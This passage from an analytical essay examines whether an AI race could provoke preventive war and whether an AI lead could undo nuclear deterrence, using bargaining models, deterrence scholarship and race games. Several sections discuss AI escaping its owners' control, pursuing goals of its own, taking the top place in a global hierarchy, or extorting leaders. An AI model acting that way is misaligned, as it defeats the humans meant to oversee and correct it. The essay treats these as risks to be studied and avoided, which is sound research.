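All these limits treat subjugation as the worst possible outcome. To see how much they depend on this assumption, we can assign a value of 1 to the whole prize, 0 to subjugation and −N to nuclear devastation. If N is 1, the gap in value between devastation and subjugation is the same as the gap between subjugation and the whole prize.

Suppose a conventional war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, and there is a chance r that it ends in nuclear devastation for both sides. With even odds of winning, attacking is worth

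(1 − r) × 0.4 − r × N.

If dominance is certain and the winner loses nothing in achieving it, waiting is worth 0.05, so the state attacks if r is less than 0.35/(0.4 + N). The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for a 75% chance of dominance. In the other 25% of cases, the balance of power does not change, and the rival can extract only what a war with the same nuclear risk would be worth to it.

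| How much worse nuclear devastation is than subjugation (N) | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war if dominance is certain | The same if dominance is 75% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equally bad) | 88% | 42% |
| 1 | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 3% | 2% |

How bad a state considers subjugation compared with nuclear devastation matters more here than most of the military details. A state that considers them equally bad would run an enormous risk of nuclear war to avoid subjugation. If it considers devastation ten times worse, even a small chance of escalation should deter it.

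Katzke and Futerman use the "equally bad" ranking to model governments that care above all about the survival of the state, for which being at an adversary's mercy and human extinction are both worst cases. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Because it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said, when discussing whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. Most people would probably side with Compton about extinction, but a nuclear war that killed a large part of two countries would be a closer case, and leaders might fear losing their own power more than their citizens would.

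A more destructive war therefore makes an attack less attractive, because a state can avoid the war by not attacking. The danger from AI itself may not discourage states in the same way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the loser keeps almost nothing and an uncontrolled AI would ruin both sides, whoever deployed it. In the model, the expected catastrophe lowers the value of waiting as much as the value of deploying, so making it worse does not slow the race. This result depends on each side assuming that the other will deploy. If one state's restraint made its rival hold back too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

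### The starting balance and the speed of the shift

The examples so far begin with two equal states, which is roughly how many people picture the United States and China. Schub (2017) found in *Unfair fights* that equality is one of the less dangerous starting points. Preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak state that is rising, for example through a nuclear weapons programme.

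In the standard model, the shift in power needed to cause war does not depend on who is ahead at the start. Schub instead assumes that fighting a weak state harms the attacker less than fighting a strong one, so a smaller shift is enough to make war worthwhile. Schub also assumes that a cautious government dislikes risk, and war is riskiest when the odds are close to even. Equal states should therefore tolerate larger shifts before they fight.

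Schub's poster on the same research uses data on 113 cases in which a state's rival had a nuclear programme and 16 shifts in capability between major powers. The estimated probability of preventive conflict was 16% for a pair as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq between 1976 and 2002. It was 21 percentage points higher on average for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq between 1987 and 2000. Schub concludes that power transitions near parity need not be problematic, and counts this as good news for the United States and China. Schub also warns that anticipated shifts do not happen at random, which could be a problem if the initial balance affects whether they occur.

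This is reassuring about gradual changes between large powers, but less so about recursion. A nuclear programme can give a weak state a way to deter attack, whereas successful recursion might let one great power dominate another. Schub finds that bargaining between near-equals fails only when the shift in power is large, and a decisive advantage is about as large as a shift can be. Caution may also have less effect, because waiting is itself a gamble when a rival might achieve dominance.

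The extended model suggests how the starting balance would matter. As before, the rising state is sure to win after the shift, and the declining state sets the terms.

| Rising state's chance of winning today | Limit if a later war is as destructive as one today | Limit if a later war costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 94% |
| 50% | 31% | 90% |
| 80% | 13% | 75% |

A state that is already weak has little reason to fight now if a later war would harm even the winner. But if the winner would be unharmed, even a state with a one-in-five chance of winning today might accept a very destructive war, because it expects to lose everything later. A stronger state still has more to gain by attacking. Consistent with this, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) finds that attacks are relatively more likely to be used to preserve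 a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one.

A slower recursion would not necessarily remove the danger. Krainin showed that small but persistent shifts in power can add up to a reason for war, and the same applies if dominance takes several years to arrive. Suppose a state can attack only at the beginning, perhaps because the rival's project will later move underground. If it doesn't attack, it can get at most the full benefit of the stakes each year until the rival becomes dominant, and nothing afterwards. With even odds of winning today and a discount factor of δ = 0.95, attacking is rational if war destroys less than about 71% of the stakes when dominance is three years away, 55% when it is five, and 20% when it is ten.

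A state that could attack at any time would do better to wait until just before its position collapsed, but it would have to know when the collapse was coming. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months or years would probably give a rival time to notice and respond. A much faster one might surprise the rival, while a much slower one might never give the leader a decisive advantage, because other states would keep up.

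### The inputs nobody can measure

The political scientist Jack Levy suggested that the motive for preventive war depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how inferior it expects to become, how likely it thinks a later war is, and whether it thinks it could win now with acceptable losses. In a conventional rivalry, a government can at least start from counts of weapons and economic output, but it has much less information for judging these things when the rivalry is over AI.

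Even the present balance is hard to assess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are often wrong. Two governments might therefore judge the same balance differently and both expect to win. One might also enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its forces.

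The effect of a future recursion is even more uncertain, because nobody has seen how quickly one would produce usable weapons. So q is a guess, and d′ depends on whether an AI that does not yet exist could defeat nuclear forces without serious losses. The chance that a strike on datacentres would escalate is also a matter of judgement, because no two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war. N depends on what a government cares about, and its own intelligence gathering could not settle that.

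Delaney estimates the probability of a similar chain of events, with the United States in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and 60% likely that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The steps are not independent, as Delaney partly acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. Lowering all three estimates by 20 percentage points would reduce the result to 8%, and raising them by the same amount would increase it to 58%.

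## Would an AI lead cancel nuclear deterrence?

A state that won the race for advanced AI could impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival with little harm to itself only if it no longer had to fear retaliation. If the loser could still destroy the winner's cities, a later war would remain ruinous for both (d′ would stay high in the extended formula), and the loser would keep much of its bargaining power. According to a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. The most extreme reason for preventive war would then disappear.

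In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary mainly because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. The size of the explosion mattered less. To undo this, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

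### Finding every weapon at once

A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of warheads almost simultaneously. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the obstacles in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, after their *Foreign Affairs* essay on the subject. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one might still suffer devastating retaliation.

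Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and because the search covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But even a navy without advanced AI can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. On land, AI could search satellite images for mobile launchers much faster than human analysts, so an attacker would have a smaller area to bombard. The defender could respond, again without advanced AI, by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and moving the real ones at night or under cloud.

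Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, goes further. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he argues that combining all this sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. Each added decoy makes the problem harder. Geist also expects AI to improve military deception, and calls it a possible "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist on intractability. A computer can often find a good approximate answer to a problem it cannot solve exactly, although an approximation is less useful to an attacker who must not miss.

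An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To be 90% sure of success, it needs a 99.9% chance against each. Real failures would not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection might expose a whole fleet, or an undetected type of decoy might ruin the whole attack.

Fearon's main objection is that the attacker could not know its odds of success. The attack would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse against the real enemy. An AI might produce better simulations, but its owners would have no data from real attacks to check them against. However intelligent it was, the AI also could not learn some facts in advance, such as which plan a commander will choose by tossing a coin in private.

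Tan provides a formula for how large the prize must be to justify a first strike:

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of mounting the attack. If we ignore I and suppose that retaliation would cost the attacker 100 times what the prize is worth, the strike pays only if π is above 99%. Tan thinks this logic would not restrain an AI race, because the winner would dominate in every domain and leave the loser with no second strike. That is the assumption Fearon disputes.

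### Shields, smuggling and submarines in lakes

A missile shield would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them all within about 30 minutes. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys. The attacker would still have the easier job, because decoys are cheap and hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably.

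Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop every bomb. Fearon points out that smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and might do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI ever made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively.

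These alternatives have dangers of their own. A bomb hidden in a rival's city deters only if the rival suspects it is there, and if the rival found it in peacetime, that could start a war. But such alternatives make it much harder for an AI leader to be sure it is safe.

Fearon allows one exception. If an AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, or extort them into obedience, he does not know what anyone could do about it. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in that case. He is wary of this kind of argument, because anyone free to imagine any capability that physics permits can always imagine one that defeats a given defence.

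### From wrestling match to auction

Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a conflict between great powers could defeat the weaker even while caring less about the outcome. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side "bids" by raising the risk of nuclear war, or by using a few weapons, until one gives way. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still bid, so the result depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger.

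North Korea is the clearest example of a weak state protected by nuclear weapons. It has 7% of America's population, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output. Before 1945, a state that weak would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a great-power ally. Nuclear weapons now make it very dangerous to invade, and American pressure has not stopped its weapons programme. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

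The same reasoning limits how much an AI lead could change the terms of peace. A state with far better drones and a much larger economy would still run a serious risk of nuclear war if it tried to conquer its rival. But it might gain a lot in places that matter less to the rival. Fearon thinks AI could make it easier for the first state that exploits it to seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this subnuclear dominance. It is a real shift in power, but a state that expects to lose influence abroad has much less reason to risk a nuclear war than one that expects to be conquered.

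Two RAND researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, listed five security problems that advanced AI might cause. The first two were a sudden advantage from "decisive wonder weapons" and a broad shift in the global balance of power. Fearon concludes that neither is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preventive attack. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make biological and chemical weapons, and that it will spread propaganda and distrust.

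He has no considered view on another problem they raise, that AI systems might threaten security by acting on their own. This leaves a gap in the case against preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a rival's self-improving AI partly because the rival may lose control of it, and a secure nuclear arsenal offers little protection against that.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, citing an unpublished manuscript by a researcher named Coates. According to Coates, a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation below an unacceptable level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Coates thinks that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough.

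### How partial advantages could add up

How much harm is "unacceptable" is a political judgement. According to Winter-Levy, most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of a rival's arsenal is of little use, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. But the US government has long pursued "damage limitation", because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20.

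An AI leader could also combine several imperfect methods to stop nearly all of a rival's warheads. Suppose the rival has 1,000. A first strike destroys 90% of them, an attack on communications keeps half of the survivors from launching, and missile defences stop 90% of those that do launch. Five get through. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If the first strike destroys only 70% of the warheads and the defences stop only 70% of those launched, 45 get through.

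Limiting the damage from retaliation would also help the leading state in Fearon's auction. In Tan's formula, a state that expected retaliation to do 100 times as much damage as the stakes were worth would accept about a 1% chance of it. If AI reduced that damage to ten times the stakes, the state would accept about a 9% chance. The rival, still fully exposed, would have to care far more about the issue to outbid it. So the balance of forces still matters in a nuclear crisis, and a lead well short of what a disarming strike requires could win concessions.

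The calculation probably exaggerates the effect. If the first few warheads to arrive hit the largest cities, destroying 90% of the weapons would prevent much less than 90% of the damage. The leader would also have to trust an estimate of its own losses that it could not test.

### Attacks on the chain of command

An attacker could try to prevent anyone from ordering a launch instead of finding the weapons. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 smaller systems, including satellites, radars and communications links, and parts of it are already vulnerable to attack. A hacker who delayed retaliation might give the attacker's other forces time to find submarines and launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could very quickly strike command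 posts, and perhaps the nuclear weapons themselves.

Fearon replies that such an attack would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target recovered. States can also disconnect the most important systems from outside networks and use printed code tables. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

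Retaliation may not need a surviving government. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

The attacker would again have trouble testing its malware. If it tried the malware on the real network, the rival might conclude that a first strike had begun. The attacker would therefore have to practise on a model of the network, even though the rival keeps the network's details secret.

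### If AI made a disarming strike affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the fullest case that a large AI lead could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a state that relies on missile defence will run out of money before its attacker does. AI that did most of the design, testing and paperwork could cut the price of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old prices.

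The leader could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and submarine wakes. Other satellites would use lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any the satellites found. In an attack, missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, which would leave the victim little time to launch on warning (before the first warheads land). Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived.

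More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less morally reluctant to attempt it.

The cost argument is weaker than it looks. In Pimpale's example, a tenfold saving only lowers the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Pimpale then imagines a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold saving. Figures from two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, do not support even a tenfold saving. Research accounts for 28–48% of their spending, administration for another 21–22%, and production and materials for the remaining 31–51%. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs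 to fall by roughly 70–80%.

Pimpale gives some reason to think these costs could fall far. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, whose cost is spread over few units. Military products also cost extra because of security clearances and compliance.

A state whose economy had grown very large might not need a favourable ratio, because it could outspend its rival. This is the best reply to Fearon's claim that economic size no longer matters much between nuclear powers. But the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States is still nowhere near being able to disarm Russia. Disarming one rival would also fall short of a decisive advantage, which Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, defines as the ability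 to disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. An America that could disarm China would still face Russia's arsenal.

### Winning without a war

A country leading in AI might also gain control over other countries without challenging their nuclear forces. It could make them dependent on its economy, or use persuasion and cyberattacks to change how they are governed. Winter-Levy accepts that this is possible, but notes that states have a poor record of using sanctions, information campaigns or hacking to make nuclear-armed opponents give up something important.

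Past failures may not be a good guide to what a far more capable AI could do. A government can threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but it would struggle to make that threat over a trade agreement, an election result or a gradual change in public opinion. If its rival advanced in steps too small to justify the risk of nuclear war, the country could lose its independence even while its nuclear weapons protected its borders.

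Fearon dismisses as fanciful the extreme version of this, in which an AI quickly persuades huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wants. He expects more propaganda to produce more division and scepticism. Economic dominance also takes time, because people have to build factories and reorganise institutions before a clever design becomes useful. The slower the process, the more time other states have to copy the technology or limit their dependence on the leader. A government that feared losing its independence would still have reason to slow its rival's AI, but an attack would risk nuclear war now to avoid a loss that it might prevent in other ways.

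### Whether defenders would have time

Almost every reassurance so far assumes that states will notice a new threat and respond to it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast rivals adapt. If rivals adapt much more slowly, one side's arsenal could be vulnerable for a time. Something like this happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, the United States never gained the ability to disarm the Soviet Union.

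*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes how recursion could greatly widen such a gap. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the next ten years would bring a century of progress. Military planning spans decades. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States formally began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. It plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. These submarines might face detectors that their designers did not expect to exist while the class was in service.

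Whether rivals could respond in time also depends on the type of breakthrough. They would see thousands of new satellites or a large network of underwater sensors, and would have years to respond. They might not notice better software that found missile launchers in data the leader had already collected.

Making research ten times faster would not speed up everything else by the same amount. Someone would still have to manufacture the sensors and place them across the oceans, often in waters where the rival could sabotage them. Generals would have to change their plans, and a president would have to trust a machine to have found every weapon. Winter-Levy expects these political and institutional delays to outlast the technical ones, though he says nobody can know by how much.

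A nuclear power that fears a rival's AI breakthrough can spend more on its own deterrent, an option missing from the bargaining models, in which a declining state can only attack or accept worse terms. It can build decoys, disperse launchers and add warheads within a few years, sooner than it could build a new submarine, and most of this is cheaper than a war. Preventive war becomes attractive only if the state expects these efforts to fail or come too late. Pimpale thinks they could fail, because the AI leader might be able to counter each new silo or missile for less than it cost to build.

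Work published in 2026 has shifted the dispute towards cost and time. It has made it harder to assume that today's defences will last for decades, though it has not shown that AI can reliably find a well-protected fleet. Fearon's conclusion is strongest if AI progress takes years to reach the armed forces. It is weakest if AI rapidly improves itself, which is also when rivals would have most reason to attack.

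### The price of keeping deterrence secure

Even successful adaptation could make nuclear war more likely. A government that fears for its command system may let junior officers launch weapons, or it may plan to fire on warning of an attack. Mobile launchers that drive faster also have more accidents. States can also automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that a system like Dead Hand helps ensure a response even if a first strike cripples the command network, but critics consider such automation highly dangerous.

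Automation may also help a weaker state in a contest over who will run more risk. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) discusses earlier experiments by the same researchers, which suggest that automated threats may be more credible because they leave less to human control. A machine may carry out a threat that a leader would abandon at the last moment. That would strengthen the loser of an AI race, but it would also remove a chance to stop a war that began with a false alarm.

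Rendall and colleagues warn that faster military AI will leave less time for decisions in a crisis and so increase the pressure to hand launch decisions to machines. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not agreed on what that promise means or how to enforce it.

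## Is AI supremacy a prize that cannot be shared?

A state that fell behind in AI but kept a secure nuclear arsenal would still have something to bargain with. But a compromise also requires something the two sides can divide, and many people think AI supremacy can't be divided. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win a race for superintelligence, and that the winner could replace the present system, in which no state rules the others, with a hierarchy. Barnett and Scher say that a state racing for a decisive strategic advantage probably intends something close to taking over the world. President Trump has made a similar claim: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If total victory and total defeat are the only possible outcomes, two rational states might fight because no compromise exists.

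### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon accepts the logic that a prize that cannot be shared can lead to war. In his $100 example, both players prefer peace if each gets between $30 and $70. If one must get everything, the other gets nothing and would rather fight.

The argument works only if the damage from war is small compared with the value of the prize. A state with an even chance of winning would give up the whole prize rather than fight if the damage it would suffer outweighed half the prize's value. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage.

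Fearon also doubts that truly indivisible stakes are common. States can pay each other, as the United States paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also link one dispute to another, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

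Governments often reject such solutions, usually because of domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that probably nobody suggested it.

Other scholars think a dispute can become indivisible through the way people argue about it. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard argues that politicians in Ulster justified their claims in ways that won support from some groups but left the politicians unable to accept the other side's claims as legitimate. She concludes that Ulster's indivisibility was not inevitable. A summary of her later book, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), lists Taiwan among the places that people wrongly assume could never have been divided. Hassner argues in *The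 Path to Intractability* that as a territorial dispute ages, people increasingly see the land as a single whole and find it harder to accept a substitute.

*Territorial Gains and Losses* argues that a shift in power may itself produce all-or-nothing demands. The rising state feels entitled to more than it has, while the declining state still judges every offer against what it used to have, so both see a compromise as a loss.

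This research is about land, but it gives some reason to be careful about describing AI development as a race. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. American leaders may help to create such a race if they keep describing AI as a contest with one winner.

Two states cannot share supremacy, by definition, since they cannot both impose their will on each other. But they can share most of what they want from it. Both can become richer, and both can be safe from attack. They could also compromise by agreeing that neither will seek supremacy.

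### Why a lottery would beat a war

Powell argues that indivisibility does not explain war even when it is real. War is itself a way of allocating an indivisible prize by chance. With p as A's chance of winning and d as the share that fighting destroys, war is worth

p(1 − d) to A, and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

Suppose the states draw lots instead, using the same odds. The draw destroys nothing, so it is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. Both do better than they would by fighting whenever d is above zero. If they are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the draw is worth 0.5 to each, while war is worth only 0.4. If A instead has an 80% chance of winning, the draw gives A 0.8 rather than 0.64, and B 0.2 rather than 0.16. The result holds even for leaders who enjoy gambling, because the draw is the same gamble without the damage.

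So a peaceful settlement exists, but the loser has no reason to honour it. An evenly matched state that loses the draw gets nothing by accepting the result and 0.4 by going to war. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but useless if the losing party can ignore the ruling and go to court. He concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist explanations for war instead of Fearon's three.

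### Drawing lots for superintelligence

Both governments would have to accept the odds of a lottery over AI, which could be hard if they disagreed about who would win a war. The loser would then have to shut down its project and let the winner finish. The loser could still attack until the winner became dominant, which might take months or years, so the winner would have to trust it not to attack or guard against it at great expense.

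Fear of nuclear war might make the loser of the lottery keep its word. With the earlier nuclear payoffs, and devastation much worse than subjugation (N = 3), the loser should accept defeat if war had more than about a 12% chance of ending in nuclear devastation. But a state with that much fear of war would probably not have attacked its rival's project even without a lottery. The lottery could still be useful if each state would back down once it was sure the other would not, because it would decide which state had to back down.

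Sharing the prize would keep either state from losing everything, but it would require trust in the winner for much longer. Under shared ownership, the two governments would run a single project that either could halt. Neither could be allowed to leave with a copy of the model's weights or run a secret project of its own. Under shared access, the leading state would let its rival use its best AI. The rival would need to know that this AI was in fact the leader's best, and that the leader would not later cut off access.

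The weaker state could not enforce such a deal. As Delaney pointed out, a state with a decisive advantage could ignore any penalty for breaking it. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake.

That is too pessimistic if it means that sharing could never prevent an attack. A state does not have to be certain that its rival will keep a promise. It only has to think the promise is a better bet than war. Suppose the rising state promises its rival a share equal to that rival's chance of winning a war today, which is 1 − p. The rival believes there is a chance t that the promise will hold, and expects nothing if it fails. Ignoring the time before the shift, the rival should accept if

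t(1 − p) > (1 − p)(1 − d),

which simplifies to t > 1 − d. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, it must be more than 80% sure of the promise. If war would destroy nine-tenths, 10% is enough. Sharing therefore demands least trust when war would be most destructive, though a government that trusted its rival so little would also look for other ways to protect itself.

### If the prize were infinite

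Some critics of MAIM think deterrence must fail because a superintelligence might bring endless wealth and power. Even a tiny chance of an infinite prize has an infinite expected value, so it outweighs the harm from any sabotage or war. On this view, each state should race whatever its rival does.

But if the prize is infinite, every plan with some chance of winning it has the same expected value, whether that chance is 90% or 1%. A state that developed AI slowly, in agreement with its rival, would also have some chance of the prize, so the calculation gives it no reason to race. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, a race that could end either way has no defined expected value.

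A very large but finite prize gives a more sensible result. Suppose racing wins a prize worth V with probability a and costs K, while an agreed project gives the state a share x of the same prize with probability b. Racing is better only if

aV − K > bxV.

As the prize V grows, the expense K stops mattering, but the chance of failure still does, so the state compares a with bx. If a rival's sabotage would stop nine attempts in ten, racing is worth 0.1V. An agreed project with a 60% chance of success and an equal split is worth 0.3V, which is three times as much however large V becomes.

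Deterrence by denial is therefore less hopeless than it looked earlier. If a state that holds back gets nothing, sabotage must succeed more than 99 times in 100 to deter it from pursuing a prize worth 100 times the project's cost. But if the state believes it would get a share of the prize by holding back, much less reliable sabotage could be enough.

The argument from unlimited payoffs also assumes that a government values its winnings in proportion to their size. Half of a vast AI economy might be worth 90% as much to a government as the whole. It would then prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of winning everything, which would be worth only 50% as much as the whole. Fearon notes that if both sides dislike gambling, they can find a deal that both prefer to war even if war costs nothing. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict,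 but they also expect it to raise fears about the balance of power. Abundance would not ease those fears, because one state's gain in power over another is the other's loss. A contest over power is therefore harder to settle than one over wealth, but its prize is still finite, because a state cannot have more than complete power over its rival.

### When the winner may get nothing

The discussion so far assumes that whoever wins the race will control the AI they build. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself take the top place in the hierarchy. Barnett and Scher think using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy, because the AI will probably have goals of its own.

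This danger gives rivals a shared interest that an ordinary contest over territory lacks. Suppose two equal states can each keep half of the stakes if neither starts a recursion. If they race, there is a chance u that the winner loses control, which costs each of them C. Measure C on the same scale as before, with 1 for winning the whole prize and 0 for subjugation. Racing is then worth

0.5(1 − u) − uC

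to each. With u = 15% and C = 1, this comes to 0.275, a little over half of what restraint offers. If C is 3, racing is worth less than subjugation.

However, two states with a shared interest in restraint may still race, because each might gain by racing alone. Two recent models give different results on this question.

### The "suicide region"

Tan first circulated the more pessimistic model in December 2025. It is the race described earlier, in which an uncontrolled AI would ruin both sides. Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of building it, π the chance that it stays under control, and D the damage to each state if it does not. When the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are

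first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, cancels out, so a state prefers to be first whenever V exceeds I/π. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, states deploy an AI even though they expect a net loss.

For example, let V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000. A state that deploys first can expect to lose 130, but if its rival deploys first, it can expect to lose 200. So it deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did. With these values of I, π and D, the suicide region covers any AI worth between 12.5 and 262.5. If D rises to 10,000, the upper limit rises to about 2,500 and the lower limit does not change.

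Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 70% chance. If losing control causes damage D = 1,000, deploying first lowers the expected damage by 100, so the state would deploy even a worthless AI to keep its rival from going first. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten states into stopping.

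One of Tan's remedies is to give the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 49% closes the suicide region, and the required share approaches half as D grows. Tan suggests a treaty that redistributes the gains after the winner deploys. But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share them, so the remedy has the same commitment problem.

### When self-interest favours a halt

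In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find more room for restraint. Two of the paper's authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. In the paper's model, each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but without that risk. A safe win is worth 1, and loss of control gives both states a payoff of −C.

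Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this kind at least a 10% chance. They stress that such estimates are very uncertain.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following results.

| Chance that a state wins if it races while its rival pauses | What the loser keeps if the winner's AI is safe | A state pauses if its rival does when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when C is above |
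|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 68% | Nothing | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 82% | 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each wants to do what the other does, so the result depends on trust. Katzke and Futerman similarly call the AI race a "trust dilemma". The lower rows show that a pause becomes easier when racing gives less of an edge or the loser keeps something.

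A government that considers extinction no worse than subjugation has a C of zero and races in every row. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the first threshold in the top row rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The thresholds also change when one state is ahead. If the leading state would win 90% of the time when both pause, then under the formulas it pauses once C is above about 1, even against a racing rival. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

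Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite warnings from scientists, the international AI safety institutes founded since 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. This is good evidence of concern, but it does not show whether any government considers losing control much worse than losing to its main rival. The Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the AI race.

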